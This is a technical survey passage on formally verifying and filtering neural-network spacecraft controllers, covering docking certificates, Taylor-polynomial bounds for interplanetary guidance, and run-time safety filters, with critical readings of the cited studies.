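A flight begins with $V$ at or below $\beta$, and every step lowers $V$ by at least $\epsilon$ until the deputy reaches the goal. This keeps $V$ below $\alpha$, so the deputy never enters an unsafe state. If $V$ also can't fall below $\psi$, the deputy must reach the goal within $(\beta - \psi)/\epsilon$ steps.

For the controller that halves the deputy's distance to the chief at each step, that distance can serve as the certificate. Let the goal be the region within 0.35 m of the chief, and let everything beyond 12 m be unsafe. With starts up to 11 m away, $\beta = 11$ and $\alpha = 12$. Each step from outside the goal reduces the distance by at least 0.175 m, so the deputy arrives within about 63 steps. This bound is loose, since the deputy needs at most five steps, but the proof requires checking only one step from each state, however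 long the flights are.

The certificate combines two functions that control theorists have long used separately. A Lyapunov function resembles energy that drains away until the system comes to rest. A barrier function keeps the system out of unsafe states and can also filter commands during flight.

### Training the controller and its certificate together

Nobody can guess a suitable $V$ for a neural controller, so Mandal and colleagues train it, in a loop with the verifier.

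1. Train a first controller with PPO.
2. Train the controller and the certificate together on sampled states, with a loss that is zero only if both meet the conditions at every sample with a small margin.
3. Ask Marabou for any state that breaks a condition.
4. If it finds one, add nearby states to the training samples and return to step 2.
5. Stop when it finds none, or after 12 hours.

Adding a cluster of states near the counterexample, rather than the counterexample alone, helps the networks correct the whole neighbourhood. The controller has two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, and the certificate has two of 30 each. These were the smallest sizes for which the loop finished in a reasonable time.

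This loop changes the controller, so the proof applies to the final network and not to the policy originally trained on the reward. The loss in step 2 has no fuel term. An assessor who has measured the original controller's delta-v and classified its motion would therefore have to do both again for the final one.

Filtering makes training easier. Simple formulas already define the goal and unsafe states, so a wrapper around the certificate network can assign fixed values of −10 to goal states and 1.2 to unsafe states. The third condition then holds automatically, and the network only has to learn values for the remaining states.

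Chaining controllers and their certificates extends the proof to larger areas. The first controller and certificate cover starting states close to the chief. The states that this certificate proves safe then become the goal for a second pair, which covers starting states further out, and so on. In flight, a simple rule switches the deputy from each controller to the next one in.

### The regions proved in 2024

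The table shows selected results. Each starting area is a square centred on the chief, and the deputy starts at rest. Mandal and colleagues attempted each proof five times. For the chains, the success figure applies to the last stage.

| Starts within (each axis) | Method | Successful runs | Average time of successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | Certificate without filtering | 1 of 5 | 3.0 hours |
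| 1 m | Filtered certificate | 5 of 5 | 1.4 hours |
| 2 m | Certificate without filtering | 0 of 5 | None |
| 2 m | Filtered certificate | 5 of 5 | 1.9 hours |
| 3 m | Filtered certificate | 2 of 5 | 1.8 hours |
| 4 m | Filtered certificate | 0 of 5 | None |
| 4 m | Chain of 2 | 5 of 5 | 1.8 hours |
| 7 m | Chain of 3 | 5 of 5 | 2.8 hours |
| 11 m | Chain of 5 | 5 of 5 | 7.7 hours |

For the largest area, Mandal and colleagues highlight a time of just over 5.7 hours. This is the sum of the fastest runs at each stage and excludes the others, including three attempts at the first stage that ran for 12 hours without success. Even so, the computing time is modest for a proof of both safety and arrival from every point in a 22 m square.

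That square covers less than 1 per cent of the area within 150 m of the chief, the distance at which the deputy starts in the original task. A mission could use a conventional controller for the long approach and hand over to the neural controller near the chief, but the deputy would then be moving, and the starting sets contain only deputies at rest. The certificate can still cover a moving deputy, because its guarantee holds for every state with $V \le \beta$. Before the handover, the on-board computer could evaluate the outermost certificate at the current state and wait if the value exceeds $\beta$.

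The guarantee of arrival is also weaker than it looks, because the margin $\epsilon$ is tiny. Mandal and colleagues set $\beta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-7}$. If the certificate's values go down to −10, the value assigned to the goal, the formula allows 110 million steps, or three and a half years with one-second steps. Most of the simulated controllers docked in about a minute, so such delays are unlikely, but the proof doesn't rule them out. Guaranteeing docking within 2,000 steps over the same range would require an $\epsilon$ of about 0.0055, and it is unknown whether the training loop would still succeed with such a large margin.

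A margin of $10^{-7}$ is also about the size of the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers near 1, so rounding errors in a flight computer could use it up.

### A bound for a wider network

*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, September 2026) proves a different property of a much wider docking network. The team took the dynamics from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, and built a new controller. A linear quadratic regulator does the basic steering, and a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons adds a correction. They trained the network by supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. Each thruster may deliver up to 5 per cent more or less than commanded.

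They compare two flights of the same deputy under different disturbances. Let $\delta x_k$ be the difference between the two states at step $k$, and $\delta d_k$ the difference between the disturbing forces. The analysis searches for a positive definite matrix $P$ and a number $\gamma$ such that

$$\delta x_{k+1}^{\mathsf T} P\, \delta x_{k+1} - \delta x_k^{\mathsf T} P\, \delta x_k \ \le\ \gamma\,\lVert \delta d_k \rVert^2 - \lVert \delta x_k \rVert^2$$

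Adding this up over all steps makes most of the terms on the left cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_k \lVert \delta x_k \rVert^2 \ \le\ \gamma \sum_k \lVert \delta d_k \rVert^2 + \delta x_0^{\mathsf T} P\, \delta x_0$$

The square root of $\gamma$ limits how strongly disturbances can push the two flights apart. Like a certificate, this argument needs only one step, but it doesn't require a training loop or a search through on/off patterns. The analysis uses only one fact about each neuron, that its output changes in the same direction as its input and by no more than the input does. This turns the search for $P$ into a convex optimisation problem.

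The most detailed version of the analysis gives a bound of 1.15 for the docking controller. The size of that analysis grows with the number of neurons, and in separate tests on a laptop it ran out of memory at 80 layers of 50 neurons. The paper's main contribution is a reduced version, which handled 5,000 such layers when it used the fastest methods for bounding the network. Its best bound for the docking controller was 1.23. An older approach, which describes the whole network by a single number, the most it can amplify a change in its input, gave 1.79 at best.

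A bound of 1.15 means that a steady disturbance of 0.01 N moves the deputy's resting point by at most 1.15 cm. It also implies that if a steady push held the deputy 10 m from its resting point, the controller would push back with at least 8.7 N, but the thrusters in the original docking task deliver at most 1 N per axis. The docking model includes the 5 per cent thrust error but not this limit. A real deputy with 1 N thrusters could behave as the bound requires only within about 1.6 m of its resting point. The method can represent thrust limits, so a future analysis could include one.

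The bound also doesn't cover the speed limit or the docking region. Without disturbances, any two flights converge on each other, but Wang and colleagues show that this alone doesn't guarantee that they settle at a fixed point. If one flight settles, they all settle at the same point, but that point may not be the chief, because the network's constant offsets can shift it. There is also no figure for the linear regulator alone, so it is unclear how much the network affects the result.

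### From the model to the vehicle

Planar docking is close to the simplest spacecraft task anyone would want to verify. Dividing each of its four state variables into 20 intervals gives 160,000 cells. Adding motion in the third dimension, along with attitude and rotation rate, brings the total to 12 variables and about $4 \times 10^{15}$ cells. Certificates avoid the grid, but their training samples must still represent the whole state space, and the verifier must search it. Rotation also makes the dynamics nonlinear, so a query to a verifier like Marabou can no longer encode a single step exactly. For the inspection task, the state would also have to record which of about a hundred points the deputy has seen.

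A proof applies to the equations the engineers gave the verifier, and those may contain mistakes. Both papers by Mandal and colleagues contain errors in the printed formulas for one time step. As printed, one formula would change the deputy's velocity by 162 m/s in response to a thrust of 1 N. This is almost certainly a misprint, since a simulated deputy that behaved this way would never dock. But an assessor should check the equations in the published code, for example by comparing single steps with an independent simulator.

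The 2024 proofs also assume that the controller knows the exact state and that the thrusters deliver exactly what it commands. Engineers could include errors by strengthening the second condition on the certificate to

$$V(x) - V\big(f(x, \pi(x + e)) + w\big) \ge \epsilon$$

for every measurement error $e$ and every disturbance $w$ within stated limits. This would raise the number of variables in the verifier's query from four to twelve. It would also need a much larger margin than $10^{-7}$, and close to the chief there might be no certificate at all if the measurement errors are comparable to the size of the docking region.

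Controllers that steer by camera pose a further problem, because nobody has an equation for the image a camera will record. In the taxiing study, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues used a second network that earlier researchers had trained to imitate the camera. It generates an image from the aircraft's position and heading, so the analysis can treat the two networks as one. To make this possible, the earlier researchers had shrunk the images from 200 by 360 pixels to 8 by 16. The proof covers every image the second network can generate, but a real camera may record glare or shadows that never appear in those images.

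## Bounding a whole set of trajectories with Taylor polynomials

The docking proofs depend on linear equations of motion. A flight between planets can last years, and gravity makes its equations strongly nonlinear, so a network that steers one needs a different kind of check. ESA's Advanced Concepts Team has done much of the work on such a check. The method expresses the spacecraft's state at the end of the flight as a polynomial in its uncertain starting state. Researchers can then study the polynomial instead of simulating flights from thousands of random starting states.

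### One polynomial for many flights

A trained network $N$ turns the state $x$ into a command, so it can replace the command in the equations of motion:

$$\dot{x} = f\big(x, N(x)\big)$$

This is a single differential equation, and each starting state has exactly one trajectory. If the network is smooth, the end state is a smooth function of the starting state, so it has a Taylor expansion in the starting error $\delta$.

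Consider a vehicle on a line whose controller is a single neuron that commands a velocity of $-\tanh x$. The equation $\dot{x} = -\tanh x$ has an exact solution, $\sinh x(t) = e^{-t}\sinh x_0$. From a nominal start at $x_0 = 1$, the vehicle is at 0.420 after one second. For a start at $1 + \delta$, the second-order expansion of its end position is

$$x_f \approx 0.420 + 0.521\,\delta + 0.145\,\delta^2$$

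| Start | True end | First-order prediction | Second-order prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.473 | 0.472 | 0.473 |
| 1.5 | 0.720 | 0.680 | 0.717 |
| 0.5 | 0.191 | 0.159 | 0.195 |
| −1 | −0.420 | −0.622 | −0.044 |

The second-order term improves the prediction near the nominal start but worsens it for the last start. The last start is 2 away from the nominal one, beyond the Taylor series' radius of convergence of 1.70, so even the infinite series diverges there.

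Nobody can solve the equation by hand for a real spacecraft, so engineers use differential algebra, which replaces every number in an ordinary numerical integrator with a polynomial in the starting errors. The computer adds and multiplies these polynomials, drops terms above the chosen order, and produces the final state as a polynomial in those errors.

Izzo, Tailor and Vasileiou (2018), in *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations*, applied this to a quadcopter moving in a vertical plane. Their network had three hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained to copy optimal flights. They expanded a sideways move of 4 m, which takes 2.06 seconds when flown optimally, to seventh order. By 3.1 seconds, the coefficients were close to zero, so flights from all starts within about 0.1 of the nominal start, their estimate of the radius of convergence, had settled into the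 same hover.

The polynomials were tested by adding 0.1 to all five state variables at the start and simulating the flight. Their predictions were accurate for most of the move but failed completely at about 2 seconds, just before the optimal arrival time. The optimal command jumps on arrival, so a network that copies it has to change its output sharply there, which may explain the failure.

The first-order terms around the hover also show how much delay a controller can tolerate. Networks with one hidden layer became unstable at a delay of about 0.14 seconds. Deeper networks copied the optimal commands more accurately but tolerated only 0.02 to 0.09 seconds.

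### The state at arrival

A polynomial that gives the state at a fixed time is awkward for a landing, because a spacecraft that starts higher or heavier reaches the ground at a different time. An event map instead gives the state when an event occurs, such as the spacecraft crossing an altitude of 1 km. For an event described by $e(x) = 0$, the computer builds the map in four steps.

1. Fly the nominal trajectory until it triggers the event.
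2. Expand the state there in both the starting error $\delta$ and a small change of time $\delta t$.
3. Insert this expansion into $e(x) = 0$ and solve for $\delta t$ as a polynomial in $\delta$.
4. Substitute that polynomial back into the expansion of the state.

To first order, the result is

$$\delta t = -\frac{\nabla e \cdot A\delta}{\nabla e \cdot \dot{x}}, \qquad \delta x_e = A\delta + \dot{x}\,\delta t$$

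where the matrix $A$ holds the first-order coefficients at the nominal event time. The numerator measures how far the altered flight is from the event at that time, and the denominator how fast the flight is approaching it. If a trajectory only grazes the surface, the denominator is zero and the map doesn't exist.

In the one-neuron example, the event could be reaching 0.420, which takes one second from the nominal start. Starting from 1.5, it takes 1.59 seconds. The first-order map predicts 1.66 seconds, and the second-order map predicts 1.57.

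Origer, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks*, used event maps to check a requirement for landing on the asteroid Psyche. When the spacecraft reaches an altitude of 1 km, its speed must be at most 15 m/s in at least 95 per cent of cases, given a 5 per cent uncertainty in its starting mass. The asteroid has an irregular shape, so they trained a separate network with 56 parameters to represent the surface 1 km above it. The controller had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and was trained on 300,000 optimal landings.

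They expanded the arrival state to eighth order and calculated its average and spread directly from the polynomial. This works because the average of a polynomial depends only on the averages of $\delta$, $\delta^2$ and so on. If starting positions in the one-neuron example are uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1.5, the average of $\delta$ is zero and that of $\delta^2$ is 1/12, so the average end position is about 0.432.

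For Psyche, the average velocity corresponds to a speed of about 10.5 m/s. Origer and colleagues assumed that the velocity components were normally distributed and found that 98 per cent of cases met the speed limit. They did not need this assumption, because mass was the only uncertain quantity and they could have evaluated the polynomial across the whole range of masses and counted the cases that met the limit. The assumption probably also made the result too pessimistic, because a normal distribution has tails that a limited range of masses may not produce. In their Monte Carlo flights, which covered a wider range of masses, every landing met the limit.

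They also compared the calculated spread with that of 20,000 Monte Carlo flights. The two differed by roughly 5 to 9 per cent, depending on the polynomial order. Random sampling should cause a difference of only about 1 per cent, so most of the gap needs another explanation.

In *High-order expansion of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations flows*, Izzo, Origer and colleagues (2025) use the term "event transition tensors" for the coefficients of an event map. The first-order coefficients form a matrix, and those of each higher order form a larger array. For a landing on comet 67P, they used a fourth-order map with starting errors of up to 25 m in position and 0.1 kg in mass. The arrival speed stayed below 0.23 m/s in 99.76 per cent of cases, and Monte Carlo runs confirmed the results. Their calculations typically took minutes. The 99.76 per cent is a probability under an assumed distribution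 of errors, so a flight could still arrive faster than 0.23 m/s.

### From a polynomial to a guaranteed range

An assessor can bound the polynomial over every start with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. In the one-neuron example with starts between 0.5 and 1.5, the linear term contributes at most 0.261 in either direction and the quadratic term at most 0.036. The polynomial therefore stays between 0.123 and 0.717.

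This range extends too low because the calculation lets $\delta^2$ be negative; the true minimum is 0.191. More seriously, the range does not extend high enough, since a vehicle that starts at 1.5 ends at 0.720. The polynomial leaves out all terms above second order, and a guarantee has to allow for them.

Taylor's theorem limits the missing part. For a second-order polynomial, the error is at most

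$$|R| \le \frac{|\delta|^3}{6}\,\max |x_f'''|$$

where the maximum is over the whole range of starts, not just the centre. In the example, the third derivative never exceeds 0.304 in size, so the error is at most 0.0063. The widened range, 0.117 to 0.723, contains every true end position.

A Taylor model does this bookkeeping automatically. It consists of a polynomial and an interval that is certain to contain the polynomial's error, and each calculation updates both. *Taylor Models* (Traut and Immler, 2025) provides an implementation with a formal proof that the code is correct. The reachability tool POLAR-Express uses Taylor models.

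The ESA studies of 2018 and 2024 estimate the radius of convergence instead. Origer and colleagues use the Cauchy-Hadamard theorem, which for one variable with coefficients $a_k$ gives

$$R_c = \frac{1}{\limsup_{k \to \infty} |a_k|^{1/k}}$$

A computer calculates only the first few coefficients, so the radius has to be estimated from the last of them. In the one-neuron example, the second-order coefficient gives an estimate of 2.6 and the third-order coefficient gives 3.1, but the true radius is 1.70. Origer and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are approximate and that each covers an error in only one state variable. For the 4.6-year transfer from the asteroid belt, they estimate that the polynomial is valid for a starting error of up to 7.5 million km along the $z$ axis if the other state variables are exact.

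They also compared each radius with the largest error that the controller survived in Monte Carlo tests, using 10,000 flights per variable. The radius was always smaller, which they say has to be the case. This is true if surviving only means reaching the surface, since the series can't describe an arrival that never happens. But convergence doesn't imply that the arrival is slow enough, because a convergent series can also describe a crash at 50 m/s.

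For the event transition tensors, Izzo and colleagues describe rigorous proof as an open problem and suggest Taylor models as a way forward.

### Dividing the start set

When a set of initial states is too large for one polynomial, engineers can raise the polynomial's order or divide the set. *Stable sets mapping with Taylor differential algebra* (2023), a study of capture orbits around Mars, notes that raising the order greatly increases computing time. Automatic domain splitting divides the set only where necessary, and *A differential algebra based importance sampling method for impact probability computation* (2018) explains how the algorithm determines where to split.

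1. Expand the trajectories around the centre of the set, and measure the total size of the terms of each order.
2. Fit an exponential curve to these sizes and extend it by one order to estimate the error.
3. If the estimate exceeds a tolerance, halve the set along the variable that contributes most to the error.
4. Repeat for each half until it meets the tolerance or reaches a maximum number of splits.

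Halving the range of a variable reduces the error limit of an $n$th-order polynomial in that variable by a factor of $2^{n+1}$, or 32 for fourth order. It also tightens the interval calculation. In the one-neuron example, using two polynomials, one for starts from 0.5 to 1 and one for starts from 1 to 1.5, shrinks the guaranteed range from 0.117–0.723 to 0.176–0.720. The true range is 0.191–0.720.

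*Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* (Evans and Armellin, 2026) combines event maps, splitting and interval bounds to assess two networks trained on time-optimal flights.

| | Rendezvous near a target | Earth to Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal flight time | 3.34 hours | 1,114 days |
| Hidden layers | 5 of 32 neurons | 5 of 64 neurons |
| Starting position error | ±55 m and ±150 m in the orbital plane | ±125,000 km in $x$ and $y$, ±25,000 km in $z$ |
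| Polynomial order | 4 | 4 |
| Pieces after splitting | 35 | 478 |
| Event | Closest approach, in position and velocity together | Entry into Mars's sphere of influence |
| Pass level | $L \le 1$ | About 326 m/s relative to Mars |
| Result | 92.2% of the start area rated safe | A large part of the set rated unsafe |

For the rendezvous, the controller has to bring the deputy close to the target and almost to rest. With $x$ and $y$ measured from the target in metres and speeds in metres per second, the measure is

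$$L = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x^2 + y^2}{5^2} + \frac{\dot{x}^2 + \dot{y}^2}{0.01^2}\right)$$

Evans and Armellin describe this as a tolerance of 5 m and 0.01 m/s. But a deputy that stops 7 m from the target still has $L$ just below 1, so a "safe" rating does not guarantee either limit separately. Five of the 35 pieces failed, all at the edge of the start area, and the highest bound on $L$ was 2.33. Some starts in those pieces may be fine, because one bad point or a loose bound is enough to fail a whole piece.

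The same effect complicates the Mars result. Evans and Armellin report that even an infinitesimal error towards $+x$ or $-y$ puts the spacecraft in an unsafe piece, and count this as evidence against the controller. But repeated halving puts the nominal start on the boundary between pieces. Because the map is smooth, a tiny error can move the spacecraft into a piece with a bad rating while hardly changing its arrival speed. Smaller pieces around the nominal start would show whether the danger is that close. The large unsafe region further out better supports their suggestion that such a controller may need retraining. The assessment also depends partly on sampling, because the pass level for Mars is 10 per cent above the highest arrival speed in 10,000 sampled optimal flights.

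Evans and Armellin say that their method rigorously constrains the outcomes, but they estimate the truncation error from the same exponential fit that controls the splitting. A fourth-order polynomial gives the fit at most five points, and the real fifth-order terms can lie above the fitted curve. The estimate also leaves out sixth and higher orders. If each order is half the size of the one before, these orders together add as much error as the fifth. An assessor should therefore treat the ratings as good estimates and run extra simulations near the boundary between safe and unsafe pieces. Evans and Armellin report no Monte Carlo check of their bounds and no computing time.

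### What makes the method costly or invalid

Both start sets in the 2026 study contain errors in position only. The starting velocity is exact, as is the spacecraft's mass in the Mars case. Adding variables is expensive, because a polynomial of order $k$ in $n$ variables has

$$\binom{n+k}{k} - 1$$

terms besides the constant. With the quadcopter's five variables, this is 5 at first order and 791 at seventh. A lander with seven variables needs 6,434 terms at eighth order for each component of its state. Origer and colleagues also studied a racing drone with 16 state variables, for which a full seventh-order polynomial would have about 245,000 terms. They stopped at seventh order for the drone and eighth for the two space missions, and name memory and computing time as the limit.

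Splitting multiplies the computation again. Halving every variable three times produces 64 pieces with two variables, 4,096 with four and about 2 million with seven. The automatic algorithm avoids many of these splits, but a large uncertainty in every variable could still produce more pieces than a computer can handle. Any piece that reaches the maximum number of splits without meeting the tolerance should count as unproven.

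Networks with ReLU neurons are a more basic problem, because their output has no derivative at its kinks. If a neuron is off throughout the nominal flight, it contributes nothing to any coefficient, so a polynomial of any order is computed as if the neuron stayed off from every other starting state too. Izzo and colleagues therefore used a smooth version of ReLU in 2018, and the 2024 and 2026 studies used sine functions. The docking proofs relied on ReLU neurons, so engineers have to choose the verification method before they train the controller. Clipping the command at the thruster's limit adds a kink even if the network is smooth.

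In POLAR, the predecessor of POLAR-Express, Huang, Fan and colleagues address activation functions with kinks. Standard Taylor models can't handle these functions, and their error intervals can grow very quickly from step to step. POLAR approximates the functions with another kind of polynomial, which needs no derivatives, and keeps some of the errors in symbolic form to slow their growth.

On/off thrust causes a similar problem. The time-optimal flights in the 2026 study avoid it because the engine is always on and the network chooses only the direction. The fuel-optimal landing on Psyche needs switching, and the network outputs a smooth approximation of the switch. This output can be expanded in a Taylor series, but the series converges only over a short range if the switch is steep. The function $1/(1+e^{-\kappa z})$ has a radius of convergence of $\pi/\kappa$ around its midpoint, so making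 the switch ten times as steep makes the radius ten times smaller. If the real engine can only be on or off, the polynomial also describes a spacecraft slightly different from the real one.

An engineer could instead treat each switch as an event, expand the flight up to it, change the thrust and continue. This works only while all starting states in a piece produce the same sequence of switches. It might suit a landing with two or three burns, but probably not a docking policy that switches its thrusters rapidly. Controllers that update their command every 10 seconds, like the inspection policies, hold their thrust constant between updates, so they also need a step-by-step expansion.

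ESA is working on faster rigorous bounds. *Accelerated Taylor models for verified integration* (2025) describes an implementation in ESA's software library audi that uses Bernstein polynomials. Over a given range, a polynomial rewritten in Bernstein form always lies between its smallest and largest coefficients. For the one-neuron example with starts from 0.5 to 1.5, the rewritten coefficients are 0.195, 0.384 and 0.717. Adding the error limit of 0.0063 gives a guaranteed range of 0.189 to 0.723, which is tighter than the 0.117 to 0.723 from simple intervals and requires no splitting.

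In preliminary tests, audi was slightly slower than TaylorModels.jl, a leading open-source alternative, for polynomials in one variable. It was 5 to 15 times faster for two variables and 8 to 155 times faster for three, where its error bounds were also tighter by orders of magnitude. The project has so far tested simplified systems, such as a spacecraft on an undisturbed orbit. A neural controller on an interplanetary transfer would add thousands of network parameters to each evaluation of the equations of motion and involve six or seven uncertain variables instead of three.

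## Checking each command in flight

Where neither a proof nor a polynomial bound covers the whole mission, engineers can use run time assurance, which places a component between the policy and the thrusters. This component checks each command against a list of limits before the spacecraft acts on it, and changes or replaces any command that would break one. Spacecraft already use a crude version called safe mode, which turns the solar panels to the Sun and tries to re-establish contact with the ground after a fault.

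The component needs only the spacecraft's state and the command, so engineers can analyse it without analysing the network. A list of limits and an equation of motion are far easier to check than the roughly 70,000 weights of the inspection policy.

### Switching and filtering

Engineers first have to define a set of safe states. From every state in the set, some available command must keep the deputy inside it, so the set excludes states in which the deputy is already moving too fast to stop in time.

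A switch passes the policy's command $u_{des}$ if the predicted next state is in the safe set $C$, and otherwise hands over to a backup controller $u_b$:

$$u_{act} = \begin{cases} u_{des} & \text{if the next state is in } C \\ u_b & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two ways to check a command. An explicit check uses a formula for the safe set. An implicit check simulates the command and then the backup controller, and rejects the command if any simulated state breaks a limit. In the paper's pendulum example, the simulation runs for up to 100 steps. The implicit check doesn't need the formula, but it requires more computing in flight.

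The alternative is a filter, which looks for the permitted command closest to the one the policy chose. For each limit $i$, engineers write a control barrier function $h_i(x)$, which is zero or positive while the spacecraft obeys the limit. The filter then solves a quadratic programme at every step. In the form that Dunlap and colleagues use, it is

$$\min_{u,\,\delta}\ \lVert u_{des} - u \rVert^2 + \sum_i w_i\,\delta_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}_i(x,u) + \alpha\big(h_i(x)\big) \ge \delta_i$$

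with $u$ inside the thrusters' limits. The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases with $h_i$. Far from a limit, $h_i$ may therefore fall quickly, while at the limit it may not fall at all. If the policy's command already meets every condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The slack variables $\delta_i$ handle conflicting limits. A negative $\delta_i$ relaxes limit $i$, with a penalty set by its weight $w_i$. Dunlap and colleagues write that the weight should be zero for limits that must always hold, but in this formula a zero weight would remove the penalty and disable the limit. Their own filter correctly gives the collision limit no slack variable.

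A switch lets engineers use a backup controller they have already verified, but switching to it abandons the task, and the backup has to satisfy every limit at once. A filter can keep the deputy on its task while enforcing several limits together, but each limit needs a formula whose rate of change depends on the thrust.

### A barrier worked by hand

Let $d$ be the deputy's distance to the edge of the keep-out zone and $v_c$ its closing speed. Braking at the maximum acceleration $a_{max}$ takes a distance of $v_c^2/2a_{max}$, so the deputy can stop in time only if

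$$v_c \le \sqrt{2\,a_{max}\,d}$$

With $a_{max} = 0.01$ m/s² and 20 m to go, the limit is about 0.63 m/s. At 5 m, it is half that. The barrier function is the margin, $h = \sqrt{2a_{max}d} - v_c$. With $\alpha(h) = kh$, the filter's condition becomes a minimum outward acceleration:

$$u_{out} \ge \frac{a_{max}\,v_c}{\sqrt{2\,a_{max}\,d}} - k\,h$$

With $k = 0.1$ per second and a distance of 20 m, the condition permits any command the thrusters can deliver at 0.4 m/s, including full thrust towards the chief. At 0.6 m/s, the deputy is still below the limit but has to brake at 0.0062 m/s² or more. At 0.63 m/s, it has to brake at full strength. If the policy's command brakes too little, the filter adds just enough outward thrust and leaves the sideways part of the command unchanged.

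This simple form neglects orbital accelerations. Under the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations, the inward pull on a deputy at distance $r$ from the chief is at most $n^2r$, about 0.0001 m/s² at 100 m. That is 1 per cent of $a_{max}$ here, and subtracting it from $a_{max}$ restores the guarantee. The simple form is unsafe for weak thrusters. A 12 kg deputy with a 1 millinewton electric thruster can accelerate at only 0.00008 m/s², less than the pull, so the formula would predict stops that the deputy cannot make.

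The formula also assumes that the filter acts continuously. A deputy that coasts at the 0.63 m/s limit for 10 seconds has 13.7 m left but still needs 20 m to stop. Dunlap and colleagues therefore ran their filter every second, while the policy chose a new command every 10 seconds. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint* (Yang and Ben-Larbi, 2026) uses a filter with explicit margins. The filter bounds how much the barrier function could change before the next check under the worst expected disturbance, and accepts a torque only if the limit would still hold at that check.

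Yang and Ben-Larbi's spacecraft had to turn without pointing its telescope into a forbidden cone, and their policy had already been trained with a penalty for doing so. In Monte Carlo tests, the penalty could not guarantee that the telescope stayed out of the cone, whereas the filter kept it out. The reward helps explain this, because each step inside the cone subtracts 10 units and each step on target adds about 10. A policy therefore gains by cutting through the cone whenever going around would add more steps than it would spend inside.

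### Fourteen constraints

The US Air Force programme described in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, known as STARS, set out to enforce 14 constraints at once. It used a barrier filter for most of them and a switch for those that engineers could not write as barrier functions. The paper names only one example of the latter, the limit on total fuel use, and doesn't explain why it needed a switch. A likely reason is that fuel use never goes down. Once the deputy reaches the limit, it is no longer allowed to thrust and may be unable to avoid a collision. A switch can act earlier, while the deputy still has enough fuel to reach a safe parking orbit, such as a free ellipse around the chief.

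The paper lists 11 kinds of constraint, two of which apply to each of three axes. Counting each axis separately gives 15 constraints, so it is unclear which 14 the programme counted. Dunlap and colleagues, who were part of the programme, used nine of the kinds in their six-degree-of-freedom inspection task. The last two columns of the table give the average share of time steps in which their finished policies broke each constraint.

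| Constraint | Limit in the inspection task | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collision | 15 m from the chief's centre | 0.144% | 0 |
| Slow down near the chief | 0.2 m/s plus 0.0077 m/s per metre of distance | 4.242% | 0.001% |
| Stay in the region | 800 m | 0.003% | 0 |
| No collision if thrust fails | 500 s of coasting | 0.989% | 0 |
| Speed on each axis | 5 m/s | 0 | 0.061–0.079% |
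| Keep the sensor off the Sun | 40° | 0.496% | 0 |
| Temperature | 10 °C | 0 | 0.007% |
| Battery charge | 1 kJ | 0 | 0 |
| Rotation rate on each axis | 2° per second | 0 | 0 |
| Point at the ground station | Not used | – | – |
| Total fuel | Not used | – | – |
| Any of the above | | 4.736% | 0.215% |

The filter prevented every violation of the collision limit. It also introduced a few violations that never occurred with the unfiltered policies, which Dunlap and colleagues attribute to conflicts between constraints. Most were violations of the 5 m/s limit on each axis. The filtered deputies almost never broke the distance-dependent limit, which allows 5 m/s only beyond about 620 m from the chief, so some must have been flying fast near the edge of the region, far from anything to inspect. The study's other results are interquartile means, which do not reveal such flights.

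The policies trained and flown with the filter used more fuel, with 15.9 m/s of delta-v against 10.9 m/s for those without it. They also took 3,264 seconds instead of 3,031 and used three times as much torque. Delta-v was 46 per cent higher, although Dunlap and colleagues call the increase slight. They tested each policy only in the configuration in which it had trained, so it is unclear from this comparison whether the filter's corrections used the extra fuel or training with the filter produced more wasteful policies.

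### One policy, flown both ways

Stephenson, Huterer Prats and Schaub, in *Autonomous Satellite Inspection in Low Earth Orbit with Optimization-Based Safety Guarantees*, avoided this problem by flying one trained policy through the same 1,000 cases with and without a filter. Their inspector fires a short burn, coasts for a time the policy chooses, then fires again. Before each burn, the filter searches for the smallest change that keeps the coasting path at least 20 m from the target. The path must also either repeat or move away for good, so the inspector should stay safe even if it never fires again.

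| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Successful inspections | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Collisions | 2 | 0 |
| Ran out of fuel allowance | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Ran out of time | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Average delta-v (m/s) | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Average duration (orbits) | 3.2 | 2.9 |

Here the filter saved a little fuel, so safety does not always require more fuel. The drop from two collisions to none would be weak evidence by itself, but the filter's constraint gives an independent reason to expect it. The simulator included atmospheric drag and the effect of the Earth's flattened shape, which the filter's equations leave out, so the test checked whether the filter's safety margin was wide enough to cover them.

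Stephenson and colleagues also widened the keep-out radius to 100 m, as an operator might for a poorly known target, without retraining the policy. The inspector stayed outside the wider radius, but the filter acted more often.

Pilone and Bucchioni report the most striking reduction in keep-out violations, using a filter with the square-root barrier worked out above. Violations fell from 33 per cent of episodes to none in 2,000, which puts the true rate with the filter below 0.15 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Average coverage was 99.2 per cent. They don't say which controller had the 33 per cent rate, though it is close to the rate for the planner that had no information about where it had drifted. They also give no fuel figure for the filtered flights.

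### The filtered system is a different controller

If $\pi$ is the policy and $F$ the filter, then in state $x$ the thrusters receive $F(x, \pi(x))$ instead of $\pi(x)$. Once the filter changes a command, the spacecraft visits states that it would not have visited under the policy alone, and the policy responds to those states. An assessor therefore has to characterise two controllers, the policy alone and the policy with the filter, and results for one don't carry over to the other.

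A filter can completely change the motion a policy produces. Suppose a policy pushes the deputy towards a point on the far side of the chief. Without a filter, the deputy would enter the keep-out zone. With one, once the deputy reaches the edge of the zone, the filter removes the inward part of each command and the sideways part carries the deputy round. The logged path is a forced circle that the policy never learned to fly.

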